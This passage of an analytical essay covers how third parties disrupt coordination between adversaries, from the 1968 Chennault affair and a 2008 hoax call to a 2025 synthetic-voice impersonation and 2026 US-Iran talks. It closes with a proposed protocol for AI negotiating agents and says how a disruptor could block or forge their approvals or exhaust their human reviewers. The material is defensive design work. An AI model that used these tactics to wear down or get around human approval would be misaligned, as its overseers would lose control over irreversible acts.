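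Chennault made waiting look more attractive to Thieu. Johnson's messages still reached him intact through the official channel, and he had no reason to think that Johnson would betray him on the day. In the stand-down game, if a private caller convinces a side that staying armed will yield 3 instead of 2, the confidence in its partner that it needs to stand down rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A side that was 60% confident would now refuse, although its confidence had not changed.

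Johnson found out because American agencies were spying on the South Vietnamese embassy. The National Security Agency read its cables, in which Bui Diem told Saigon that Republican friends were encouraging it to stand firm. The FBI tapped its telephone and watched Chennault. On 2 November the FBI reported that she had passed on a message from an unnamed "boss" to hold on. Thieu announced the same day that South Vietnam would not attend the talks. Johnson told the Republican leader in the Senate that this was treason. Nixon telephoned Johnson the next day and denied any part in it.

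Johnson learned of the interference before the election but kept it secret. To publish it, he would have had to reveal the wiretap and the intercepted cables, and he had no proof that Nixon himself had given the instruction. Nixon won by less than one percentage point.

The contacts are well documented. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, put the file in an envelope, which the Johnson presidential library opened in 1994. Evidence linking Nixon to the contacts took longer to emerge. His biographer John A. Farrell found notes that Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman had taken during a telephone call in October 1968, and made them public around the start of 2017. According to the notes, Nixon wanted Chennault to keep working on South Vietnam and asked about other ways to "monkey wrench" Johnson's plan.

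Whether she changed the outcome is much less certain. Thieu objected to sitting opposite the National Liberation Front as an equal, and he could follow American opinion polls himself. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state under Johnson, later judged that probably no great chance of peace had been lost. Saigon joined the talks in January 1969, and the war lasted until 1975.

### A hoax call after the Mumbai attacks, 2008

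On the night of 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in a Mumbai hotel, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against those behind the attack. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* broke the story eight days later and reported that the alert had lasted about a day.

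India and Pakistan were not negotiating a stand-down, but neither wanted a war, and each had reason to arm if it expected the other to strike. The caller also chose the moment well. If the killings in Mumbai had already lowered Pakistan's estimate of the chance of Indian restraint from 9/10 to 6/10, a threatening call would make an attack seem as likely as not, even if such a call was only one and a half times as likely when India meant to attack as when it did not.

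India and Pakistan cleared up the matter with help from the United States. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state at the time, wrote in her 2011 memoir that she learned of Pakistan's alarm and spent some time trying to reach Mukherjee. When they spoke, he said he was in his constituency and asked whether he would be away from Delhi if India were about to go to war. This reassured her more than a plain denial could have, because a minister planning an attack would also have denied it.

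The two governments later disagreed publicly about the call. Mukherjee said he had not made it and found it worrying that a neighbouring state might act on a hoax. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, maintained that caller ID had shown an official Indian foreign ministry number. If so, Zardari's staff had trusted a number that an impostor can fake. Calling the ministry back would probably have exposed the caller, who could not have answered its telephone.

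A year later, *Dawn* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for the kidnapping and murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and reported that he had used a mobile phone in his cell. A jihadist who wanted India and Pakistan at war would fully fit the definition of a disruptor. The identification rests on what investigators told one newspaper. There is better evidence that a call took place, because Pakistan's government confirmed receiving one and India denied making it.

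The hoax's role in causing the alarm is less clear. In Rice's account, Mukherjee said that Pakistan's foreign minister had misread stern words in a genuine conversation between the two men. A misunderstanding and a forgery may both have contributed to the alarm that weekend.

### An artificial voice, 2025

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging service Signal in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left at least two of them software-generated voice messages imitating Rubio. The *Washington Post* reported the episode on 8 July after obtaining a State Department cable about it. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

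The 2008 hoax needed a man who could sound like Mukherjee throughout a live conversation. Anyone with recordings of a public figure and suitable software can fake a voicemail, and the recipient can't question the speaker. The recipients could still detect the fraud by calling the State Department on a number they already had.

Nobody has publicly identified the impostor. The cable suggested that the aim was to gain access to information or accounts, which would make the false voice a means of spying rather than an attempt to turn governments against one another. Because the targets included ministers in three countries, the impostor could have used the same tool to send a false threat or a false concession. The case is good evidence that impostors will try the method on foreign ministers, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to wreck a deal.

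### A leaked call, 2025

On 14 October 2025, while the United States and Russia were discussing an end to Russia's war in Ukraine, President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff spoke by telephone with Yuri Ushakov, President Vladimir Putin's foreign policy adviser. Witkoff recommended that Putin call Trump, congratulate him on the ceasefire in Gaza and suggest a similar plan for Ukraine. Putin and Trump spoke two days later, the day before Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, visited the White House. On 25 November, Bloomberg published transcripts of Witkoff's call with Ushakov and of a separate conversation between Ushakov and the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev.

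Dmitriev called the transcript of his conversation fake. Ushakov complained about the leak and suggested it was meant to hinder the talks, while Trump defended Witkoff's advice as normal negotiating. Some members of Congress wanted Witkoff dismissed. Witkoff still met Putin in Moscow on 2 December, so the leak did not stop the channel.

Neither the person who recorded the call nor the person who gave it to Bloomberg has been publicly identified. Interception alone need not hurt the two sides, and a spy service that wants to keep listening has good reason to stay quiet, because publishing a transcript alerts the speakers, who may then change phones. Whoever released this one either gave up a source or had none to protect. An opponent of the emerging plan might accept that loss, as might an official who thought that Witkoff was too close to Moscow and that the public ought to know, or a faction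 in either government with a quarrel of its own.

Any damage was mainly to relations between Washington and Ukraine, which was not on the call. Ukraine had to decide how far to trust Washington as a go-between, and it now had a record of the American envoy coaching the other side. Genuine messages can damage trust just as forged ones can, and denying them is useless.

### Iran's negotiators, 2026

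In early July 2026, several American news organisations reported that US officials had feared an attack on the Iranians they were negotiating with. *US officials believed Israel plotted to kill Iran's Araghchi, negotiators*, by Barnes and Fassihi in the *New York Times*, cited current and former American officials who believed that Israel might have been plotting to kill Iran's chief negotiators, foreign minister Abbas Araghchi and parliamentary speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, during the spring's talks. According to some of the officials, Washington asked other countries in the region to warn Iran.

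The United States and Iran were the two sides, and Israel was the suspected disruptor. Israel and the United States were partners when the war began on 28 February, and Barnes and Fassihi report that the opening Israeli strike, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew partly on US intelligence. In *US warned Iran about Israel's aims to assassinate leaders* (*Washington Post*), Hudson and Nakashima describe how the two allies then diverged. US officials concluded that Iran's rulers would stay in power and sought a deal, while the June framework agreement ruled out Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's goal of regime change.

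Iran had reason to be wary of Washington as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Witkoff was due to meet Iranian officials in Oman in June 2025 but did not attend after Israel attacked several Iranian military leaders a few days beforehand. In February 2026, Omani mediators called a round of talks in Geneva productive, and the next round was already scheduled when the strikes began. The United States took part in those strikes, so that time one of the two sides broke off the talks itself.

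Some of the killings are undisputed. Israel killed Iran's top national security official, Ali Larijani, in mid-March, and also killed Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister. Barnes and Fassihi write that both were then involved in negotiations with the United States. A Western official told Hudson and Nakashima that Larijani's killing was the turning point, because it removed someone Washington might have dealt with. The killings damaged the channel, but that doesn't show why Israel carried them out. Israel was trying to bring down Iran's government, and US officials accepted that senior Iranians could have been legitimate targets in the intense phase of the war.

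Araghchi and Ghalibaf were reportedly on the same target list. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had been temporarily removed from it while Washington explored talks. Ynet's *US, Israel take 2 top Iranian officials off target list*, which relayed the story, gave the period as several days. NDTV added that mediators from Pakistan, Turkey and Egypt had warned Washington that killing the two men would probably rule out a diplomatic solution. A US official and a Middle Eastern official told the *New York Times* that the administration had learned around then that at least Ghalibaf was on an Israeli list, and had asked Israel not to act on it.

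One episode rests on Iranian accounts. Before a meeting with Vice President JD Vance in Islamabad in April, Iran asked the United States, through Pakistan and Qatar, to guarantee that Israel would not attack its delegation. Pakistani fighter jets escorted the Iranian planes from the border and back. On the way home, according to two Iranian officials and an adviser who was on board, Iran's security forces told those aboard Ghalibaf's plane that Israel planned to attack it and that two Israeli jets had entered Iranian airspace. The plane made an emergency landing in Mashhad, and the delegation drove about eight hours to Tehran. The officials and the adviser offered no public proof of the intelligence. No attack followed, either because the warning was false or because the landing foiled a real plan.

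In a statement on 3 July, the Israeli prime minister's office called the *New York Times* report of a plot to kill Iranian negotiators "a complete fabrication of reality", according to NDTV's *'Fake News': Israel Rejects Report On Plotting To Kill Iranian Negotiators* (2026). The Israeli embassy in Washington declined to comment. Liptak, Lillis and Treene's CNN article, *US officials attempted to warn Iran*, reports that two US officials also confirmed the warnings, but it found no immediate sign that US intelligence had known of a specific plot. The article notes that Israel's top defence official has spoken publicly of wanting to kill senior Iranian leaders.

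Officials in Washington may have feared a plan that did not exist, so their fear and the denial can both be genuine. There is good evidence that they were afraid and sent warnings, though every American source is anonymous. Three news organisations published the claim within days of one another, but their sources may overlap, so the reports are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Nobody has shown that Israel tried to kill either man to stop the talks.

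A warning could protect the talks as well as the negotiators. With the earlier figures for a strong partner, an attack would cut Iran's trust in Washington from 0.7 to 0.44. Suppose that a sincere Washington would send a warning half the time, and an insincere one only one time in ten, because the warning could foil its own plot. The warning alone would then raise Iran's trust to 0.92, and a later attack would lower it only to 0.80. These figures are invented, and the effect shrinks if Iran suspects that Washington sends warnings to look innocent. The warning also has to reach Iran, and Liptak and colleagues write only that US officials "attempted" to warn it through intermediaries. None of the three reports describes Tehran's reaction.

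The only public threat to the negotiators came from President Trump. An opinion article in Common Dreams recounts that on 21 June, some 80 minutes into talks in Switzerland, the Iranian delegation learned that Trump had told Fox News that the negotiators would "never make it back to their country" unless the Strait of Hormuz stayed open. The Iranians protested to the mediators and walked out, then came back. Vance later said that the talks had gone on past one in the morning. Iran could ask the mediators about the remark at once, and Vance was in the building to answer for it, but a delegation can't respond to a rumour of a plot in this way.

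### How the June agreement failed

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum on 17 and 18 June, but it had collapsed by mid-July. Krauss's Associated Press report, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026), traces the failure to the clause on the Strait of Hormuz, through which a large share of the world's oil passes. Iran had promised its best efforts to let commercial ships through without charge for 60 days. Iran read this as a right to manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls later, while the United States and others held that the strait should be open and free, as before the war.

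The text had reached both sides intact and both had signed it, but they disagreed about what it meant. Common Dreams blames the mediators for carrying proposals back and forth over long distances without sitting the parties down to explore what each wanted from the clause. A disruptor could exploit such a gap, but this disagreement arose without one.

The United States began a new round of strikes on 7 July in response to Iranian attacks on ships. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes the ceasefire as close to collapse after a second round of strikes. *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported on 14 July that each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. Israel seems to have played a small part in the collapse. Its fighting with Hezbollah, the Iran-backed movement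 in Lebanon, had delayed the Swiss talks by two days, but Krauss found in mid-July that the ceasefire in Lebanon had largely held while fighting resumed on the other fronts.

Iranian hardliners may have mattered more. Four days after the Swiss talks, a ship was attacked, and Trump responded by bombing missile and drone sites. Common Dreams attributes the ship attack to Iranian hardliners who rejected the deal. If that is right, the attack resembles the mortar rounds from the ridge, except that the attackers belonged to the accused side. But the article gives no evidence of who ordered it. Iran's government also claimed the right to direct traffic in the strait, so the attack may have been official policy.

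In the autumn the threats spread to the other side's messengers. Srugim's *איראן באיום קטלני לישראל*, an Israeli report from October, relays a *New York Times* story in which two senior Iranians confirmed that Iran was preparing to attack American diplomats and officials. They argued that the killing of dozens of Iranian leaders and some of their relatives had made Americans legitimate targets. Officials who have reason to fear for their lives will travel and meet less, regardless of which side started the attacks.

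The Jewish Chronicle's *Mission against Iran 'still not complete,' declares Israeli defence minister* relays a later report by Israel's Channel 12 that Netanyahu and Mossad had tried to organise an operation against Iran on the eve of Israel's election on 27 October, and that the United States had found out and stopped it. The claim fits the pattern of Washington restraining its ally, but it comes from one broadcaster and includes neither the operation's target nor its aim.

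Both negotiators were still in their posts in late November. Araghchi said Iran's proposal for reopening the strait remained on the table and nothing had changed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*. Ghalibaf told parliament on 24 November that Iran would not resume negotiations until the United States met seven conditions, as Libnanews' *Iran* reported. The channel had narrowed, and Araghchi said in an interview that only Qatar and Pakistan were still passing messages between the two governments, according to Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi*, which summarised the interview for the outlet's pro-Hezbollah readers.

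The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (1 December 2026) reports that the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers through the strait, where Iran said ships were striking mines. Days later, an American official said there were no direct negotiations. Vance met senior officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to coordinate the channels to Iran and align the messages that mediators carried, according to Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*, which relays the American news site Axios. Even without tampering, mediators who bring different versions of an offer can make the side that made it look dishonest.

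Better messages might not be enough to get two sides to stand down. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) describes two governments that each think time is on their side. Trump was counting on the blockade to force concessions, and Iran had raised its demands after Republican losses in the midterm elections. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, said that each side was defining the end of the war in a way the other couldn't accept. If so, the United States and Iran were no longer playing the stand-down game by the end of the year, and a third party would have had no coordination left to disrupt.

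### The cases nobody hears about

In most of these episodes, exposure depended on luck or on someone the disruptor couldn't reach. A chamberlain chose a good hiding place. American agencies happened to be reading their ally's cables, and an American secretary of state got through to Mukherjee. These cases show that someone tried a method and how others found out, but North and South can't learn from them how often the method works.

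Suppose disruptors secretly interfere with 100 agreements and wreck half of them. When interference fails, the two sides are still talking and can compare what each received, so they discover the interference 40% of the time. When it succeeds, they blame each other and discover it only 10% of the time. The public then learns of 25 attempts, 20 of them failures, and might conclude that interference works one time in five when it works half the time. The bias could also run the other way. If a war follows and investigators search the archives, they may uncover 40% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, because nobody thinks most of the failures are worth investigating. Interference would then appear to work four times in five.

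Without the intercepted cables of 1968, Johnson would have had no way to tell whether a third party had interfered. He would have seen Thieu seem to agree in October and refuse in November, and he could have attributed the change to Thieu's domestic politics or to bad faith.

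## Arrangements that let two sides coordinate despite interference

North and South can prepare for interference while they can still meet or trust their line of communication. They need several arrangements, because a code that exposes a forged letter doesn't help when a radio is jammed.

### Direct lines and backup routes

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send and translate. The next year the two governments opened a direct teleprinter line, so translators on each side worked from a written text. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as the backup. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock so they would soon notice a break. Accidents cut the cable several times, including once when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. The governments agreed to add satellite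 links in 1971 and fax machines, which could carry maps, in 1984.

In a second agreement in 1971, each government promised to tell the other at once about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. If North made the same promise, it would report a jammed radio to South by another route, and South would not have to guess what North had heard.

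In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene and, because the flights were ambiguous, used the line to explain them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Moscow might have read the flights correctly anyway, so the episode is better evidence of how the line works than of what it prevented.

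A standing line also protects against impostors, because operators call a number they already know. India and Pakistan, whose leaders had faced a hoax call in 2008, have such a line between their senior operations officers. In May 2025, after four days of strikes, the Pakistani officer used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. American officials had been pressing both governments, so the line probably helped arrange the ceasefire more than it caused it.

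A communication line is useless if one side will not answer it. South Korea used to call North Korea twice a day. When the North stopped answering on 7 April 2023, officials in Seoul first thought the cause might be a technical fault, and they took several days to conclude that the North had cut contact on purpose.

The United States and Iran agreed on a communication line in June 2026. Its purpose was "to avoid incidents and miscommunication" so that commercial ships could pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the *Joint Statement* from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Pakistan, the other mediator. Egypt Independent's *Mediators say Iran and US form communications line for Hormuz* (2026) reports that the line would last for the 60 days set out in the two countries' memorandum. CBN's *US Opens New Communication Channels with Iran, Hezbollah* quotes Vice President Vance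 as saying that Iran would send somebody from its Revolutionary Guards to Doha to work with somebody from Central Command, the headquarters of American forces in the region.

Iranian institutions soon contradicted each other about whether the line existed. Demir's *Iran says 'direct communication line' established with US over Hormuz* (2026) reported that on 26 June state media said the line existed and would help carry out Article 5 of the memorandum. The Guards denied this, according to The New Region's *Iranian state TV, IRGC clash over existence of US communication line* (2026). Euronews' *IRGC denies direct hotline with US, as Trump warns of ceasefire violations* (2026) reported that their spokesman called the claim a "sheer lie" and said that no such line would ever exist. A day later, Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged*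 (2026) cited a security source who confirmed the line but called it political. Perhaps Iran's diplomats had accepted a line that the Guards, whose forces were attacking ships in the strait, had not. If so, an American officer who received a promise over the line would not know whether it bound the Guards' forces launching the drones.

There is no good evidence that the line ever operated. On 1 July, the Chinese outlet Red Star News reported that the United States had only begun to set it up, and Common Dreams called it "apparently non-operational". When strikes resumed, Qatari, Pakistani and other mediators made several calls between the two governments on 8 July, according to the daily news roundup *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* (2026). Three days later, the United States struck again after a missile damaged a cargo ship (Axios, *U.S. and Iran trade strikes after IRGC declares Strait of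 Hormuz "closed"*, 2026). By October, Washington was answering an Iranian proposal through Qatari intermediaries (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran calls US response to Hormuz proposal insufficient*).

A working line might not have saved the agreement. Hours before a drone hit a cargo ship in late June, the Guards had warned that ships could pass safely only on routes that Iran chose. If the attack enforced that policy, it did not result from a misunderstanding that a call could have cleared up.

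The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a line meant to keep working when ordinary networks fail. It would let the leaders of nuclear-armed states send short, authenticated messages from simple devices. The messages would travel over a mesh network, in which each relay passes a message to any neighbour it can still reach, so a disruptor could not stop them by destroying one cable or station. No crisis has tested the idea, and even a perfect mesh would not solve the problem Seoul had in 2023, when North Korea stopped answering its hotline calls.

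### Signed and numbered messages

A digital signature lets South detect forged or altered messages. North has a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to South. North's computer combines the secret number with the text of a message to produce the signature, and South's computer uses the other number to check the signature against the text. If the group in the hills changes "six o'clock" to "eight o'clock", the check fails, and the group cannot produce a signature that passes without the secret number. Web browsers rely on such signatures every day, so the mathematics behind them has been tested far more than any other arrangement here.

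The first exchange of public numbers is the weak point. A disruptor who controls the line during that exchange can substitute its own numbers for the real ones, and all its later forgeries will then pass the check. North and South should therefore swap numbers in person, or compare them over several routes.

A signature alone doesn't stop a disruptor from replaying an old message, because last month's order to man the trenches still has a valid signature. If each message also has a serial number and an expiry time, South can reject any message whose number it has already seen and any offer that a roadblock has delayed past its expiry time.

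Signatures fail when the wrong person has the secret number. The officers who tried to stop Japan's surrender took a dead general's seal and stamped an order with it, and the guards obeyed. The equivalent for North would be a stolen laptop or a captured code officer. Two sides who encrypt their messages also need to know whose key they are using. The impostor who posed as Marco Rubio used Signal, which protects a conversation with an account but does not prove who opened the account.

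Signatures don't guarantee that a message arrives, so a disruptor can still block or delay it. How much a blocked message hurts coordination depends on what North and South have agreed to do when they hear nothing.

### Rules for silence

Suppose North and South have already stood down and check in with each other every hour. Each day's payoffs are those of the stand-down game. At dawn on Monday, the group in the hills cuts the line in both directions.

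They might have agreed to go back on alert if communication stopped. In that case, both sides rearm on Monday and need a full day after the line returns to arrange another stand-down. Or they might have agreed to stay stood down for 48 hours unless attacked. The table shows what each side gets from Monday to Thursday.

| How long the line is down | Resume alert on silence | Stay stood down for 48 hours |
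|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 | 16 |
| One day | 12 | 16 |
| Three days | 8 | 12 |

If the two sides resume alert whenever the line goes silent, the disruptor benefits from cutting it. One day of jamming causes two days of standoff, and even one hour would cause about 25 hours. Under the 48-hour rule, the disruptor gains nothing from one day of jamming, and three days of jamming cause two days of standoff. It also has to keep jamming for two days while couriers walk across the valley.

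Even without deliberate interference, accidental failures would defeat the alert rule. If each check-in has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all 48 of a day's check-ins (24 in each direction) arrive is under 9%, so the stand-down would usually end on its first day.

Under the alert rule, a disruptor can also leave one side exposed. If it blocks only South's check-ins, North hears nothing and goes back on alert, while South still hears from North and stays off alert. The 48-hour rule delays this danger and gives North time to tell South, over the half of the line that still works, that it has heard nothing and will go back on alert at dawn on Wednesday.

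The two sides also have to agree when the 48 hours start. If North last heard from South at five and South last heard from North at seven, their deadlines fall two hours apart. They can avoid this by ending the stand-down at a fixed time, such as noon on Friday, whatever messages get through. Computer scientists call a permission that expires at a set time a lease. Renewing the lease brings back the problem of the last message, because a disruptor can let North's offer of an extension through and block South's acceptance. South would then think the stand-down continues while North prepares to rearm. If the two sides start the renewal on Wednesday, the disruptor has to block every route for two days to cause this.

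Armed forces have used both kinds of rule. From the late 1950s, American bombers on alert could fly towards the Soviet Union, but they turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on, so jamming their radios would have made them return. British prime ministers, by contrast, write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander would treat silence from home as part of the evidence when deciding whether to open the letter, so it is important that he has other ways to check whether the government has survived.

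The exception "unless attacked" lets the disruptor end the stand-down by faking an attack. If jamming no longer works, the group in the hills can cut the radio and fire mortars at South from the ridge beside North's lines, leaving North unable to deny responsibility. The rule therefore needs to define an attack. North and South might agree that soldiers crossing the river end the stand-down at once, while shells of unknown origin lead to an inspection.

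### Steps that both sides can see

Opposing armies can observe each other's behavior without a radio. On the Western Front in the First World War, enemy units often kept informal truces that they had not negotiated. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes these truces, drawing on Tony Ashworth's research. Some gun crews shelled the same spot at the same hour every day, which showed the enemy that they could aim well and were choosing to do no harm. Senior commanders who wanted more fighting eventually ordered raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers couldn't fake these raids because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof, and the truces broke down.

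Small steps can get two sides started when neither trusts the other enough for a full stand-down. Suppose North thinks there is a 0.45 chance that South is willing to stand down. A full stand-down is worth 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to North, less than the 2 it gets by staying armed. Now suppose each side can first withdraw a tenth of its guns in plain view of the other, with a tenth as much at stake. A willing South takes this step, and an unwilling one takes it one time in four as a bluff.

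North sees South take the step with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.59. If South takes the step, North raises its estimate that South is willing to 0.45/0.5875, or about 0.77, and withdraws the rest of its guns. If South doesn't move, North keeps the remaining nine-tenths in place. North's average payoff is about 2.6, made up of 0.235 from the first step, 1.62 from the cases in which South proves willing, and 0.74 from those in which South doesn't move. This is more than North would get from either a full stand-down or staying armed.

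The result depends on how often an unwilling South bluffs, and South risks little by bluffing when the step is small. Andrew Kydd, a co-author of the model of spoilers and trust, has argued that a gesture reassures only if an untrustworthy side would lose too much by making it. North therefore wants steps large enough to deter bluffing but small enough that it can survive misjudging South. A patient enemy could also cheat after several honest steps.

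Reciprocal steps taken without a treaty have worked between nuclear powers. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later. Neither side agreed to inspections, however, and stored warheads are much harder to count than guns in the field. Western officials later doubted that Russia had finished its cuts.

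A disruptor can't jam a hillside, but it can shell the guns as they withdraw, or wait for fog.

### Guarantors and joint investigations

When a shell lands, the two sides need someone to establish who fired it. In August 2010, Israeli and Lebanese soldiers fought a deadly skirmish after Israeli troops began cutting down a tree near the border. UN peacekeepers checked the site, found that the tree stood on the Israeli side of the line, and brought officers from both armies together the next day. The fighting did not spread, though both governments had other reasons to avoid a war.

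An investigation works less well when one side does not take part. In May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four rounds at a South Korean guard post, and South Korean soldiers fired back. The UN Command, the American-led body that oversees the armistice, found that both sides had violated it, but could not tell whether the first shots were deliberate. The UN Command had asked North Korea for information and received no formal answer.

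The war over the Strait of Hormuz produced a similar dispute, which apparently no joint body examined. About six months into the war, the tanker *El Gaia* exploded. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis Deepens as Iran Claims Tanker Mine Strike* reports that the Guards' navy said the ship had struck mines, while Central Command said Iranian forces had hit it. Inspectors from both sides could have looked at the hull, since a mine usually tears it below the waterline and a missile above. That would show how the damage happened, but it would be harder to show who had laid the mine. A hacked ship leaves even less to inspect. AVDD reported that in late November, American investigators were still considering both Iran and Russia as suspects in cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial vessels, and one official said they had found no evidence against Iran.

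The June agreements included a body for such disputes in Lebanon. The mediators' statement describes a "de-confliction cell" that joined the United States, Iran and Lebanon, with the mediators' help, to make sure that military operations stopped. CBN reports that it would exclude Israel, whose forces were fighting in Lebanon and whose government had not signed the memorandum. The cell's members could record that a shell had landed, but Israel would not be there to explain or deny firing it.

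A biased guarantor may excuse its friend's breaches, but one that cares only about peace is hard to believe, as Kydd showed in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). Suppose a mediator wants only for both sides to stand down. He will tell North that South is ready no matter what he saw in South's camp, so North learns nothing from him. North's closest ally would suffer if North stood down alone, so North has reason to believe that ally when it vouches for South. South needs an ally of its own for the same purpose. Two partisan witnesses, each trusted by one side, may therefore reassure both sides better than one neutral witness.

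A disruptor can also attack the guarantor. In Rwanda, the extremists carried out the plan that a defector had revealed to the UN commander, killing ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April 1994, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. In eastern Ukraine, jamming repeatedly cut off monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from their drones, and a paramedic on one patrol died in 2017 when his vehicle hit a mine. That December, Moscow withdrew its officers from a joint centre where they and Ukrainian officers were supposed to help arrange local ceasefires.

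The trusted party in a digital exchange of signatures has an advantage over a border inspector, who has to arrive before rain fills the craters. The two sides need to contact the trusted party only in a dispute, and they can do so at any time.

### Secret talks

Disruptors cannot target talks they don't know about. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators met secretly in Norway for much of 1993, while the official talks in Washington made little progress. Hamas carried out attacks during those months, but it could not time them to the secret meetings. This protection ended when the agreement was announced, and neither leadership had prepared its public for the deal before more attacks followed.

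When two sides communicate in secret, few witnesses can settle a dispute over whether a message was sent. In February 1993 the British government received a message through a secret link that relied on go-betweens. The message, supposedly from the leaders of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), said that the conflict was over and that they needed advice on how to end it. When the link became public that November, Martin McGuinness, a leader of Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, denied sending any such message. The two sides published conflicting records of their exchanges, and the government had to correct errors in its own. People still dispute who wrote the message. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, so the dispute didn't end the contacts for good.

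A signature would have proved who wrote the message, but the sender could not then have denied writing it if someone stole it. In 2004, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer published a method that lets the recipient confirm who wrote a message without giving outsiders that proof. The two sides share a secret number and use it to mark their messages. When South receives a message with a valid mark that it didn't make itself, it knows that North wrote the message. An outsider who steals the message cannot tell from the mark which side wrote it, because either could have made the mark. This protects North if the text leaks, but South cannot prove to a mediator that North sent the message if North later denies it.

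Each side could instead leave a signed copy of its message with a witness, who opens the copy only if that side denies having sent the message. This again requires a guarantor, as well as a safe that nobody can break into.

### A protocol for AI agents

AI agents that negotiate for two principals could combine these arrangements in software. The following steps are a proposal.

1. The humans on both sides agree on the messages that the agents may send, such as "offer", "accept", "postpone" and "I have heard nothing since six". Each message has a serial number, an expiry time and a signature. An agent never treats free text as a change of plan.
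2. If an agent hears nothing, it keeps doing what it was already doing until a fixed hour, tries the other routes and takes no step that it cannot undo within a day.
3. Each agent posts a fingerprint of every message on a public record that neither side controls and that nobody can edit. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the text. Short answers such as "yes" need random padding, or an outsider could guess the text by testing both answers.
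4. Before any irreversible act, an agent needs a fresh signed approval from a human on its own side and word from a witness who has reached the other side by a separate route.
5. When messages go missing in a way that affects a decision, the agent sends a human the list of gaps, the routes it tried and the entries on the public record.

North can learn from the public record whether South answered, even if the answer is lost. If North's agent finds a fingerprint at the expected hour but no matching message, somebody or something stopped the message. North can then ask for another copy and has little reason to suspect that South refused to answer, although it still doesn't know what the answer was.

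Researchers have proved part of the first step and part of the fourth. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which a designer writes one description of who sends what to whom, and software turns it into a separate program for each agent. In the paper's example, a planner sends a plan to an executor and sometimes also to a human reviewer, and an orchestrator combines the result with the review. If the orchestrator read whatever arrived first, it might take the executor's result when it needed the review, and the group would get stuck. The software prevents this by making the planner send the orchestrator an extra message about whether to expect a review.

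Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs are free of deadlock, so the agents can always complete any run they have begun. The proof checker Lean has verified every result. The guarantee also covers plans that a language model writes while the system is running, as long as they follow the rules of the language. It does not cover what the models output, whether their tools work or whether the group succeeds at its task.

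A designer can also require human approval before an external action, and the separate programs keep that order. The designer is responsible for setting the order. In the example, the reviewer and the executor may work at the same time, so a critical review could affect the final report but come too late to stop the plan.

The proof assumes reliable delivery. Messages wait in a queue, in order, until the receiver takes them, and nothing in the model can delete one. If a disruptor destroyed an approval, the agent that needed it would wait forever, because the language has no statement for timeouts. A message may also stay in its queue for any length of time, so the proof does not guarantee that two agents will both act by a deadline. Designers would have to add timeouts and work out what happens when one agent gives up while the other is still waiting.

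Parts of the proposal have been in use elsewhere, but nobody seems to have tried the whole with an outsider interfering.

| Part of the protocol | What supports it | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | A proof that agents do not get stuck if every message arrives, and a test in which a software team with set outputs for each stage resisted altered messages better | Two agents with different principals |
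| A default for silence | Bombers that turned back without an order, and time-outs in ordinary networks | Whether language models keep to it once they grow suspicious |
| A public record | The logs in which browser makers require website certificates to appear | Records of messages between negotiating agents |
| Approval before irreversible acts | A proof that the programs keep the order the designer wrote | Approvals that a disruptor blocks or forges |
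| Referral to a human | One test network, where an operator reached a suspicious agent through a second service | Repeated referrals that a disruptor causes on purpose |

A disruptor can attack the last two parts too. It can block the approvals, which stops every irreversible act while the block lasts. North and South lose little if most of the benefit comes from steps they can reverse, such as leaving the trenches, and only a few steps, such as blowing up a bunker, have to wait. A disruptor can also block one confirmation an hour so that the human gets 24 reports a day and soon approves them unread. The agents could collect minor gaps into a daily report and call the human immediately only when an irreversible act is pending.

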